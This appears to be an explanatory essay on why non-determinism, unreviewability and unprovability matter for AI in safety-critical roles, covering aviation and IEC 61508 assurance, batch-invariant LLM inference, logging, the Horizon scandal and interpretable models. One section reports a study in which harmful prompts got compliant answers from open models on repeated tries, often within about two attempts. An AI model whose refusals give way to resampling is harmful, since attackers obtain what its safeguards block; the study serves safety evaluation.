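# Why non-determinism, unreviewability and unprovability matter when AI systems are used in critical roles

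## What is the argument, and what does ordinary critical software have to show?

Critical software is software whose errors can kill or injure people, cause major damage, or wrongly decide a serious matter for a person, such as bail or a diagnosis. It flies airliners, shuts down reactors and sets railway signals. For more than forty years, engineers have been working out what the maker of such a system must show before anyone relies on it. Their methods rely on properties of ordinary programs. An investigator can rerun a program on a past case and get the same output, a reviewer can read its code, and for some programs an engineer can prove that the code meets a written specification for every input the specification covers.

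Systems built on neural networks often allow none of this. They may be non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can give different outputs on different runs. They may also be unreviewable, meaning that no person can read their workings and judge from them whether the system will behave correctly, and unprovable, meaning that no mathematical proof is available that the system meets the requirement that matters. Engineers disagree about whether these deficits should keep AI out of critical roles or whether a good enough record of results can make up for them.

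### One valve

A pressure vessel in an industrial plant bursts if the pressure climbs too high, so a sensor reads the pressure, a small computer compares the reading with a limit, and a valve opens when the reading reaches that limit. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) uses this example in its *Overview of IEC 61508 & Functional Safety* (2022), a guide to its general standard for electronic safety systems. The valve must open within two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, and the sensor, computer and valve together must reduce the risk by a factor of 150.

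Before the plant starts, its owner has to defend both the timing and the factor. If an unprotected vessel would burst once in ten years, a factor of 150 reduces that to about once in 1,500 years. Safety functions of this kind are idle most of the time, according to University of Edinburgh course notes on IEC 61508, so the relevant measure is the probability of failure on demand. Here, that is the chance that the valve stays shut when it has to open, which is about one in 150.

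A dozen lines of code could do the computer's part. Most of the work lies in giving reasons to trust them.

### From hazards to code

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call this work assurance. It means justifying a claim that a system will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so no more often than a stated bound. It starts with hazard analysis, in which analysts go through the design with a list of prompts (what if this output is late, wrong or absent?) and change the design wherever the result would be harmful. For the valve, a wrong output includes opening at normal pressure and venting hot gas over a walkway. A fix can introduce new hazards, as a fire-suppression system does when it fails, so analysts repeat the analysis several times.

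This produces written requirements about changes in the world, such as that the valve must open within two seconds of the pressure reaching 2.6 bar. Engineers then write a specification of what the computer must do to bring that about, such as send the signal within a tenth of a second of a high reading, and programmers write code to the specification. Bloomfield and Rushby's scheme then calls for three checks. For *intent*, reviewers ask whether the specification delivers the requirement, given stated assumptions about the sensor and the valve. For *correctness*, they ask whether the code does what the specification demands. For *innocuity*, they check that any code not called for by a requirement, such as the unused parts of a mathematics library, does no harm.

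These checks depend on links that a person can follow. Aviation's software guidance has long required developers to trace requirements to code and tests (Rushby, 2015, *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*). Some of these checks must also be independent, which the software vendor Ansys defines as being done by someone who did not produce the item under review.

Testing alone cannot show that software meets the failure rates aviation demands (about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours). According to Bloomfield and Rushby, confidence therefore comes mainly from examining the design and construction for faults, supplemented by a feasible amount of testing.

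### More evidence where more is at stake

The current aviation guidance is DO-178C, which dates from 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one means of showing compliance, though not the only one, in its 2017 circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*. Developers assign each piece of software a design assurance level according to the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft, and the level determines how many objectives they must meet. The counts below come from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools.

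| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: multiple injuries or deaths possible | 69 |
| C | Major: minor injuries, reduced safety margins | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

The large step is between levels D and C, where the evidence begins to cover the software's internal design. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructed the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. At level D, the evidence links high-level requirements directly to the executable code. From level C upwards, it also links them through the software's architecture and low-level requirements.

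IEC 61508 instead grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 1 function cuts risk by a factor of more than 10 and up to 100, and each further level multiplies that range by ten, up to 100,000 at the top of SIL 4. The valve, with a factor of 150, is SIL 2. These factors can be measured for relays that wear out, but a software mistake is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. Engineers call such faults systematic, and the software company itemis explains in its glossary that nobody can put a meaningful probability on them. The standard calls for stricter methods of specification, design and verification as the level rises.

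Many control-system failures start in the specification, before anyone writes code. The IEC cites a study of 34 control-system incidents by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which attributed the primary cause to the specification in 44% of cases and to design and implementation in 15%. The sample is small, but it suggests that readable or proven code is not enough for safety, because code can be proved to meet its specification and still be dangerous if the specification is wrong.

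The conventional method has a good record. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airplane incident to faulty software, though they had traced some to faulty requirements that the software then carried out. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes came later, and Bloomfield and Rushby list its MCAS flight-control function among system failures, a class in which components often work as required but interact in ways nobody foresaw. The explanation for the good record is weaker than one might expect. Holloway and Graydon repeatedly found no stated reason in DO-178C why meeting a given group of objectives should be enough, and their separate paper *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* says that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work. Trust in the conventional method therefore rests partly on its results, which gives some support to people who would judge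 AI by its results too.

### Neural networks, as component and as author

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Engineers choose the form of the formula, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. No engineer writes the numbers or puts a requirement into any particular one. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) compares training to fitting a curve through points. Where the points are sparse, the curve still gives a value, and nothing marks that value as a guess. In nearly all deployed systems, developers fix the numbers once training ends. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to continue text, which it does one token (a word or word piece) at a time.

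Such a system can do very well on average and still be wrong in a given case. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a visual-inspection network that is right on 95% of images. Inspecting a large item may take 30 images, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 78.5%.

An AI system can play two different roles in controlling a plant. It can run as part of the control system, where a neural network uses the pressure reading, and perhaps camera and microphone feeds, to decide whether to open the valve. Or an LLM can write the control program, which engineers then check and compile, so the plant runs ordinary code with no AI in it. The LLM might write a different program tomorrow from the same instructions, but that does not change how the installed program behaves. Engineers can rerun that program, read it and in principle prove things about it, provided it is not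 too long or tangled.

Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, study uses of the second kind across the engineering of safety-critical systems. They sort these uses by how much autonomy the LLM has, how much impact its work has, and how far people can observe the artifact it produces. They expect substantial benefits, but also a significant source of development risk where engineers omit safeguards. An objection to AI as component needs further argument before it applies to AI as author.

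### The argument and its published form

Put as premises, the case against AI in critical roles runs:

1. Nobody should give a system a critical role without justified confidence that its dangerous failures will be rare enough.
2. Such confidence comes from reproducing the system's behaviour, reading its workings or proving its properties.
3. The AI system offers none of these.
4. Therefore it should not hold the role.

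Premise 2 doesn't specify whether a critical system needs all three of determinism, reviewability and provability, or only one. If one is enough, an engineer can answer the argument by restoring any of them. If all three are necessary, a good deal of accepted software also fails, because DO-178C makes formal proof optional and covers it in a supplement. The sensible reading is that the three are sources of evidence, and that a system needs enough evidence from them combined for the risk it poses.

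Eerke Boiten, professor of cyber security at De Montfort University Leicester, defends a version of the argument in *Does current AI represent a dead end?*, an article for BCS, the British professional body for computing. The aggregator Best of AI listed it on 27 December 2024. His central idea, compositionality, comes from formal methods, the mathematical side of software engineering, where he spent his first twenty years of research. Engineers manage large systems by understanding the whole from the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. A neural network has parts, but knowing what each one computes does little to explain what the network does.

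He concludes from this that the network cannot be tested exhaustively, because it has too many possible inputs and states, or piece by piece, because it has no meaningful components. Test coverage, the measure of how much of a program the tests have exercised, is not useful either, because the entire network takes part in every computation. If outputs vary between runs, a correct answer on a test is evidence that the system can answer correctly, but it is little evidence of how often it will.

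Ordinary software can also have too many possible inputs to test them all, even in a function that just adds two 64-bit numbers. Programmers can still test it well because they can see in the code that all inputs taking the same branch get the same treatment, so a few tests can cover billions of inputs. They can't make that inference about a neural network, and Boiten's points about components and coverage explain why. After retraining, a developer can rerun the old tests on the new network, so Boiten overstates the problem when he says regression testing is impossible. But the developer loses any assurance that behaviour outside those tests stayed the same, because the change is not confined to one place.

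Boiten concludes that professional responsibility requires avoiding current AI systems in any serious application. He allows them as parts of larger systems where people can reliably detect and manage the errors, and in fields such as weather prediction, where users always expected probabilities. Judging the systems of 2024, he also forecast that exponentially more training would bring only modest gains in plausibility and no foundational gain in reliability. By April 2026, Thomas and Wagner were writing that LLM capabilities had increased rapidly, making it attractive to use LLMs for almost every engineering task. Boiten's structural points still hold, because a more capable network is no easier to analyse part by part. But they concern what engineers can know about a system, and a system can become safer without anyone being able to show it by his methods.

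### The reply from results

People who work near the vessel care how often it bursts, and a tester can estimate that frequency without inspecting the software. Suppose a network-driven valve failed on one demand in 10,000 and a valve run by a fully readable program failed on one in 150. More people would die if we insisted on the readable program so that we could explain its behavior. Nobody reads a surgeon's brain or proves it correct either, and hospitals rely on examinations and the surgeon's record. On this view, premise 2 is false because measured performance is itself a source of confidence, and reproducing, reading and proving are only ways of predicting that performance.

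The reply also somewhat weakens Boiten's point about variable outputs, since a tester can run the same case a thousand times and count the results. But someone has to run enough trials, under conditions close enough to real use, to support the rate claimed. Bloomfield and Rushby think testing alone cannot do this at the highest levels of criticality.

### Having one property without the others

Premise 3 treats the deficits as if they always occur together, but a system can have some without the others. A network gives the same output for the same input every time if its weights are fixed and it runs without random choices on one machine that does its arithmetic in a fixed order. After an accident, an investigator can replay each of the network's decisions but may still be unable to tell why it made them.

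A program can be non-deterministic and still be readable and proven to meet a bound on its errors. One example is the Miller–Rabin test, which cryptographic software uses to look for prime numbers and which fits on a page. It picks numbers at random, so a non-prime may pass on one run and be caught on the next. Mathematicians have proved that each round misses a non-prime at most one time in four, and that more rounds make the risk as low as the user likes.

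A points system for bail might add two points for each missed court date and one for each recent arrest. A judge can read the rules in a minute and get the same total from the same record every time. No one has proved that the system is fair, because people have not agreed on how to define fairness formally.

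## Why can the same input give different outputs, and what does that cost?

Unlike the points system for bail, an LLM asked the same question twice usually gives two differently worded answers, and sometimes the answers disagree. Engineers can switch off the most familiar cause with a single setting, but others come from how servers divide up their arithmetic or from changes outside the model.

### Sampling

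At each step, an LLM computes a score for every token that could come next. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the LLM again on the longer text. Most chat services pick the token by sampling, which means choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities.

A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely tokens come up. The software divides each score by the temperature T before it computes the probabilities, so a token i with score zᵢ gets the probability

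pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 these become about 91%, 7% and 2%, and at 2 they become about 52%, 28% and 20%. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%. "Temperature zero" therefore means always picking the most probable token, which engineers also call greedy decoding.

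Developers have good reasons to sample. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic CHAOS* that greedy text tends to be repetitive, and that a model often does better on mathematics problems if it produces several sampled solutions and the software takes the most common final answer. Sampling doesn't have to prevent a replay, because computers normally get their "random" numbers from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed yields the same sequence. An operator who records the seed can repeat the draw as long as the probabilities come out the same the second time, but on an ordinary server they often don't.

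### Rounding, and the other people on the server

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that the AI company published in September 2025, illustrates this with a format that keeps three digits. In that format 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250, because there is no room for the rest of 1253.4. Every such rounding loses information, and what it loses depends on the order of the additions. The post's sharpest example uses a standard 64-bit number format and the number 1e20, which is a one followed by twenty zeros:

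(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Near 1e20, the floating-point format can only represent numbers 16,384 apart. Adding 0.1 to 1e20 therefore changes nothing, and subtracting 1e20 then leaves zero. Subtracting 1e20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In a less extreme test, the laboratory added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all tiny.

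A network's output depends on an enormous number of additions, and because of rounding errors, adding in a different order changes its last digits. A computer that always adds in the same order makes the same errors, so something must change the order between runs. Most AI arithmetic runs on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that spreads the work over many small processors called cores, and nobody can predict which core will finish first. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this unpredictability is not the cause, though many engineers thought it was. According to the laboratory, an LLM producing text normally performs no operation in which finishing order affects the sum. When it multiplied the same two tables of numbers on a GPU a thousand times, it got identical results every time.

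The order of addition changes because servers process many users' requests together, in batches. When the batch is large, each core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. When it is small, that would leave most cores idle, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and combines the partial results, which changes the order. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the last digits of one user's result depend on how many other people are using the service. Such a server lacks *batch invariance*, the property that a request's result does not depend on which other requests the server computes alongside it. Switching to another kind of chip does not fix this by itself.

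Differences in the last digits matter when two tokens are almost tied. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny disturbance reverses their ranking, and since each later token depends on the text so far, the rest of the recipe may change too.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured these disturbances directly in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran four open models on several NVIDIA and Huawei chips, put each test question in a batch with up to 15 unrelated ones, and recorded how much each token's probability changed between runs. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, and by similar amounts across that range, while those near 0 or 1 barely changed. The pattern was similar for every model and chip. If one model's answers vary more than another's, it probably has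 near-ties more often or writes longer answers, which give near-ties more chances to occur. Fu and colleagues suggest that engineers may be able to use the token probabilities from a single run to estimate how vulnerable an answer is to these disturbances.

Thinking Machines Lab also measured the effect on whole answers. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to a large open model from Alibaba's Qwen family, with each answer running to 1,000 tokens. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so the difference was harmless, but the same mechanism can change a token that a diagnosis depends on.

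The laboratory then changed the operations that add up long lists of numbers so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers came out identical.

### Changes outside the arithmetic

A company that rents out an LLM can change the model's weights without changing its name. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and supplies a "system fingerprint" to help them notice changes. A change of weights is worse for an investigator than a varying batch size because, if the provider has retired the old weights, the customer has no setting that can restore them.

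New equipment can also change the output for the same input. Thinking Machines Lab does not claim that results will match across different GPUs or software versions. An airline that wants to replay a decision fifteen years later may have to keep the old chips and libraries as well as the model's weights.

AI agents add another source of variation. An agent is an LLM that works in a loop, calling tools such as a search engine or a database and reading the results before its next step. For example, an agent that advises a plant on whether its pressure vessel may run might read the sensor history, maintenance records and staff rota. These change between morning and afternoon, so the same instruction leads to a different input, and even a deterministic model may correctly give different advice. Small differences also build up, because a slightly different search phrase at one step returns different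 documents for the next.

How much a hosted model's output varies depends a good deal on which model the customer picks. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) compared nine models from seven providers and found a 5.8-fold spread in determinism.

### Are neural networks non-deterministic by nature?

People often say that AI systems can give different outputs for the same input. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues that governments should ban generative AI from controlling weapons. She calls rule-based AI deterministic, but writes of neural networks that "even with the same input, the outputs will be different".

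Taken literally, the claim is wrong. With fixed weights and arithmetic and no sampling, a trained network always gives the same output for the same input, as the 1,000 identical answers demonstrate. Even ordinary servers sometimes repeat their answers exactly. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran two small open models five times per prompt at temperature zero, without any special precautions. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer to the last character on 73.4% of prompts, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B did so on only 17.6%. The practical problem is therefore real, but it comes from the serving software and the settings. Rule-based programs can vary too, if they draw random numbers or if several parts run at once and their timing matters. Later in her paper, Cummings treats the question better by placing systems on a scale according to how likely they are to return the same answer.

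The distinction matters in practice for the valve. A small network inside its controller would process one reading at a time on one chip, with no other users and no reason to sample. Making its outputs reproducible would take almost no extra effort, provided the engineers avoided the few operations whose results depend on timing. An LLM on a shared cloud server is at the other end of Cummings's scale.

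Her stronger objection to AI in weapons concerns hallucinations, which are answers that a model has partly or wholly fabricated. She wants the ban to last until developers can reliably predict them. If non-determinism were the main objection, a manufacturer could answer it by switching on a deterministic mode, but a deterministic model can produce the same hallucination every time.

### What repeatability costs

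Adding numbers in a fixed order leaves some GPU cores idle, so it takes longer. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short requests to an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. The standard version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving LLMs, took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42.

The developers of SGLang, another serving program, soon built on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35%, compared with 61.5% (from 26 seconds to 42) for the laboratory's version. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because LMSYS used 256 much longer requests and compared SGLang with its own normal mode. Its average also leaves out one of three alternative versions of the attention code, which was 45% to 55% slower. The individual slowdowns included in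 the average ranged from 24% to 46%. In the hardest of LMSYS's repeatability checks, which mixed prompts of different lengths in random batches, the normal mode gave up to 18 distinct outputs over 50 trials and the deterministic mode gave one.

SGLang's deterministic mode also covers sampling. Each request can have its own seed. The software uses it to compute a small, random-looking adjustment to every token's score, then picks the token with the highest adjusted score. The text still varies between seeds, but the same input and seed always produce the same text.

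In September 2025 this mode didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, and results could still vary when the software split a model across more than two GPUs. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. These limits were specific to this program. Thinking Machines Lab made the model in the Feynman experiment repeatable, and that model was a mixture of experts.

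By 2026 both SGLang and vLLM had deterministic versions, though Joshi and colleagues report that these were still noticeably slower. An organisation that runs an open model on its own machines can therefore get exact repeatability, using roughly a third more computing time according to the SGLang figures. A customer of a closed model depends on what the provider offers, and OpenAI, as quoted by Joshi and colleagues, promises only "mostly consistent" behaviour. For a critical role, the extra computing is a small burden compared with the rest of the assurance work, unless the system can already barely meet its response deadline.

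### What is lost when nobody can rerun a case

Suppose the vessel bursts because an LLM-based controller left the valve shut. Investigators feed the recorded sensor readings back in, and this time the controller opens the valve. They can't tell whether the accident came from an unlikely random choice, a near-tie between outputs that went the other way because the server was busy, or a faulty recording. If the same version still exists, they can run the case thousands of times and count the failures, but they can't identify the cause of this failure from a failure rate. To check for a near-tie, they would need to know the batch size at the time of the accident, which hardly anyone records.

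The repair is just as hard to confirm. An engineer changes the controller, reruns the fatal case and sees the valve open. But if the old version failed on those readings once in a hundred runs, it would also have passed a single rerun 99% of the time. The engineer needs hundreds of runs to tell whether the repair worked, but would need only one if the program were deterministic.

Regression testing, in which developers rerun old tests after a change to see what it broke, has a similar problem. If 2% of 1,000 tests give different results between two runs of an unchanged system, developers see 20 false signs of change and can miss a real fault among them. Researchers can be misled in the same way. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built an LLM-assisted tool for hazard analysis and gave it written principles to follow. In an early experiment, the tool's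 coverage of the principles seemed to jump to 100%. When they repeated the work with deterministic settings, the jump disappeared, and they published the failure as a warning.

People who want to contest a decision also need to rerun the system. Someone who suspects that an AI system recommended against bail because of his address would want to change only the address and see whether the recommendation changes. If the recommendation sometimes changes even when the file stays the same, a single comparison can't show whether the address mattered. An official or the defendant's lawyer could also rerun the case until they got the answer they wanted.

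Variation is also a problem for tools that check other software. In aviation, the document DO-330 sets out how developers qualify a tool, which means showing that they may rely on its results without checking each one independently. According to Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) in *ESBMC*, a survey of a program that searches for proofs and errors in code, the developer has to define the tool's intended behaviour, plan its verification, report and resolve anomalies, and control versions so that certified work uses the qualified one. They list no explicit requirement that the tool give the same verdict twice, but evidence from last month's trials supports using the tool today only if it still behaves as it did then. Each release that changes the tool's capabilities may need a new qualification, and an LLM service that changes without notice could hardly meet that condition.

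Dantas and colleagues, who include the lead developer of the ESBMC program, see a related problem when LLMs propose code repairs. An LLM that gets an identical prompt twice, with the temperature unchanged, may fix the bug properly the first time and get the fix slightly wrong the second time. They call this a structural obstacle in safety-critical work, where they say regulators require reproducibility. A fixed checker that rejects bad repairs reduces the danger, but they don't think it fully solves the problem.

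### Refusals that flip

Developers train LLMs to refuse harmful requests, and testers commonly check this by sending each harmful prompt once. Larsen tested how reliable a single try is by sending 876 harmful prompts to four open models at four temperatures, with five seeds each, for a total of 70,080 responses. Another LLM, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. A prompt "flipped" if its responses did not all get the same label.

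| Model | Flips at temperature 0 | Flips at temperature 1 | Flips across all 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

These figures overstate how often a model moved between safe and unsafe behaviour. Counting partial answers as refusals lowers the average across all settings from 24.9% to 11.4%. The flips also cluster where the rules are unclear. Larsen roughly sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text were highly unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were.

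Some of the variation came from the judge, Claude, which ran at its default temperature of 1 and sometimes gave different labels to identical responses. That explains at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero. A tool that labels identical texts differently would be a poor candidate for qualification, and here it was used to measure the consistency of other models. For the two models that both Claude and a second judge had labelled, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5% when Larsen kept only the responses on which the judges agreed. He warns against attributing the whole drop to the judges, because discarding disputed responses may also discard real variation.

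The models have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and Larsen leaves open whether larger ones behave the same way. Still, the results show a weakness in testing each prompt only once. Of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, 454 produced at least one compliant answer, and a tester who tried each combination once would have recorded many of these as refusals. For half of the 454, an attacker would need no more than about two tries on average to get a compliant answer. Setting the temperature to zero made single responses much more consistent, even without batch-invariant arithmetic. For Llama, a single response matched the majority verdict 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.

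### What a log can recover

Operators who can't reproduce a run can at least record what the system did. The hazard-analysis tool that Tetteh and colleagues built saves a file for each run that lists the versions of the tool and its code, the model's name, the temperature, the seed and the exact command that started the run. For each call to the LLM, it also records the time, the step of the analysis, the length of the prompt and response, and any error.

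A full record of inputs, outputs and versions shows what happened. It can show that the valve controller received a reading of 2.7 bar and left the valve shut, which rules out the sensor and points to the controller. For an agent, it can preserve the records and search results that each tool returned, so investigators can see them as the agent received them. Accident investigators have worked this way for decades, using flight recorder data to work out what happened without repeating the flight.

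But a log records only what the system did. It can't show whether the repaired controller would have opened the valve, whether a different address would have changed the bail recommendation, or how often the failure would recur. Answering those questions requires running a working copy of the same system from the starting conditions in the log, so recording a model's name is little use if the provider has deleted the model.

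With batch-invariant arithmetic, a log must record only the request, the seed and the exact versions of the model, software and hardware to allow an exact replay. Otherwise, it might also need the other requests that shared the batch, which belong to other customers and may be confidential. Zhou describes a looser check for models that can't be repeated exactly, in which a verifier reruns the recorded inputs and flags any output that differs by more than a declared threshold. The more a model varies, the looser the threshold has to be, and the more the check will miss.

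By default, Tetteh and colleagues' tool stores prompts and responses as hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the text, instead of storing the text itself. A hash protects confidential material and can later confirm that a document is the original, but nobody can recover the text from it. If the original is gone, an investigator knows that the model gave some response but can't find out what it was. An operator of an AI system in a critical role should therefore keep the full text and restrict who may read it.

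### Reproducibly wrong

If a programmer types 26 bar instead of 2.6, the controller will be deterministic but will never open the valve in time. Repeatability makes such a mistake easier to find and fix, but does not prevent it.

Exact repeatability is of limited help with future cases, because a system hardly ever receives exactly the same input twice. Two photographs of the same runway differ in thousands of pixels, and two doctors describe the same symptoms in different words. Joshi and colleagues report that models which look perfectly reliable on a standard prompt fail substantially more often when someone rephrases it, reorders it or adds noise. They distinguish exact repetition from "semantic stability", where the meaning of the answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. A plant owner needs the valve to open at both 2.61 and 2.62 bar, and a controller could be exactly repeatable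 at both pressures while getting one of them wrong.

It can also be hard to prove that ordinary software failed. Between 1999 and 2015, Britain's Post Office prosecuted more than 700 people who ran or worked in its branches, largely because Fujitsu's accounting system, Horizon, showed money missing. The English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless the defence produced evidence that it wasn't. Fujitsu held the error records and detailed transaction data, but in many cases the Post Office neither obtained nor disclosed them. In December 2019, High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the branch knowing. One bug intermittently stopped terminals in the same branch from sharing their records. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in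 April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

Horizon had no neural network, and programmers could read its code, but that did not help a sub-postmaster who had no access to the code or the error records and faced a court that assumed the machine was right. A defendant disputing the output of a hosted AI system would start with the same disadvantages. Even if the court ordered full disclosure, the provider might be unable to reproduce the disputed output. The right to inspect and rerun a system therefore has to come with the technical means to do so, and Horizon is a reason to establish that right before the system goes into use.

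### The case for keeping the variation

Joshi and colleagues think the pursuit of identical outputs is a mistake because an LLM represents a range of possible answers with their probabilities, and forcing it to give one answer per prompt hides that range. They say that one deterministic run per prompt makes models look both less capable and less fragile than they are, and that it misses rare but dangerous outputs. They also report that methods that compare several lines of reasoning get worse when every line has to be the same. And once an attacker finds a prompt that defeats a deterministic model's safeguards, it will work every time.

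Much of this is right as advice on testing, and Larsen's results support it. A tester who looks at only one output per prompt learns too little about a system that samples its outputs in use. Even if a system always picks the top token, failures found by sampling can warn of failures on slightly different prompts. Joshi and colleagues propose a weaker standard that suits testing, distributional reproducibility, under which individual answers may differ but their frequencies stay the same. The claim about the valve was also about a frequency, no more than one failure in 150 demands, and a tester can estimate a frequency without exact repetition.

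It is a much weaker argument against exact replay in critical roles. Joshi and colleagues list not sampling as a condition for bit-for-bit determinism, but SGLang's seeds allow sampling and bit-for-bit determinism together. An operator can draw twenty different lines of reasoning with twenty recorded seeds, take a vote and reproduce the whole vote a year later. The operator can also keep a record of the model's uncertainty by saving the token probabilities, which every run computes.

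Variation is also a poor defence against attackers, who can try again, as Larsen's median of two tries suggests. If an attack works every time, the developer can at least reproduce it and check the fix on that prompt. The case for variation is stronger when thousands of identical controllers are in service, because an input that defeats one will defeat them all. An operator worried about this can give each controller a different seed and record which seed each one has.

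## Why can an AI system, or the code it writes, not be reviewed line by line?

Even if an operator can replay every decision a valve controller has made, someone still has to judge whether its next decision will be right. For ordinary software, that judgment rests partly on people reading the code. Readers can follow almost nothing in a neural network. Code written by an LLM is readable, but the LLM can produce it faster than people can read it.

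### What reviewers do

Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a colleague reads and comments on before anyone merges it into the main program.

Reviewers can find faults that tests miss. Suppose the valve's program counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number to check that its latest pressure reading is recent. The counter returns to zero after 49.7 days, and the check then goes wrong. A two-week test would not reveal this fault, but a reviewer who knows the size of the counter can spot it in a minute.

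Reviewers also ask why each piece of code is there. A programmer might add a command that holds the valve shut during maintenance and forget to remove it. Testers are unlikely to test for the command because no requirement mentions it, but a reviewer who tries to match every line to a requirement will find it. The reviewer then signs the work, so if the vessel bursts, investigators can ask a named engineer why she thought the code was safe.

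The evidence that review works is decent but not overwhelming. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking wider participation in review with fewer defects after release, and other research finding that a smaller share of review comments is useful when the change is large. The first link is a correlation and doesn't establish that review prevents defects, because well-run projects may both review more and make fewer mistakes.

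### Why reading the weights does not help

A network with a single unit might compute 5 × pressure − 13 and open the valve if the result is zero or more. The pressure limit, 2.6, isn't written in the network, but a reviewer can find it by dividing 13 by 5. A larger network might have a thousand units that each compute a different sum, many of them also using the vessel's temperature and the sound from a microphone. The network combines their outputs and opens the valve if the total is zero or more. No single weight contains the pressure limit, and changing one weight may shift the limit slightly while also changing how the network responds to temperature and sound.

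Reading 8 billion model weights at one per second would take about 250 years, and reading them faster would not help because no weight is right or wrong by itself. The values come from training, so no engineer can explain why one weight is 0.031 and not 0.029.

Engineers can still review the training program, the examples and the tests, and they may notice, say, that the examples include no cold starts. This is useful, but it only shows what went into the network, not what the network learned. The most critical systems require near-complete understanding, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning at present. Researchers have proposed several substitutes for such understanding.

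### Explanations after the fact

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a network's output, produced afterwards by a separate method. One common method, LIME, would make many slightly altered copies of a defendant's bail file, record the network's recommendation for each, and fit a simple formula to the results. The formula might give most of the weight to missed court dates.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to relying on such formulas. If the formula always agreed with the network, the court could use the formula alone. If it doesn't always agree, it is wrong about the network in some cases, and the defendant can't know whether his is one of them. Even when the two agree, the formula might reach the result differently, for example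 by using the defendant's address where the network used his age. His lawyer would then spend the hearing contesting a calculation the network never made.

Post-hoc explanations can still give developers reason to suspect a fault. If a heat map shows that a network reading chest X-rays is responding to the hospital's label in the corner, its developers can check by covering the label. But a sensible-looking explanation is poor evidence that the network is sound.

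### Models that people can read

Rudin proposes instead using models that are simple enough to read, such as points systems, short lists of rules and small decision trees. An example in her paper has three rules based on age, sex and past offences. On data from Florida, those rules predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system used in American courts.

Reading a model can reveal faults that testing misses. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that estimated a pneumonia patient's risk of death by adding up contributions from individual factors and some pairs of factors, each of which doctors could inspect. The model rated patients with asthma as lower risk because those in the records had died less often, but they had done so because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide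 whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that kept these patients alive. Testing on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the fault, because those records contained the same pattern.

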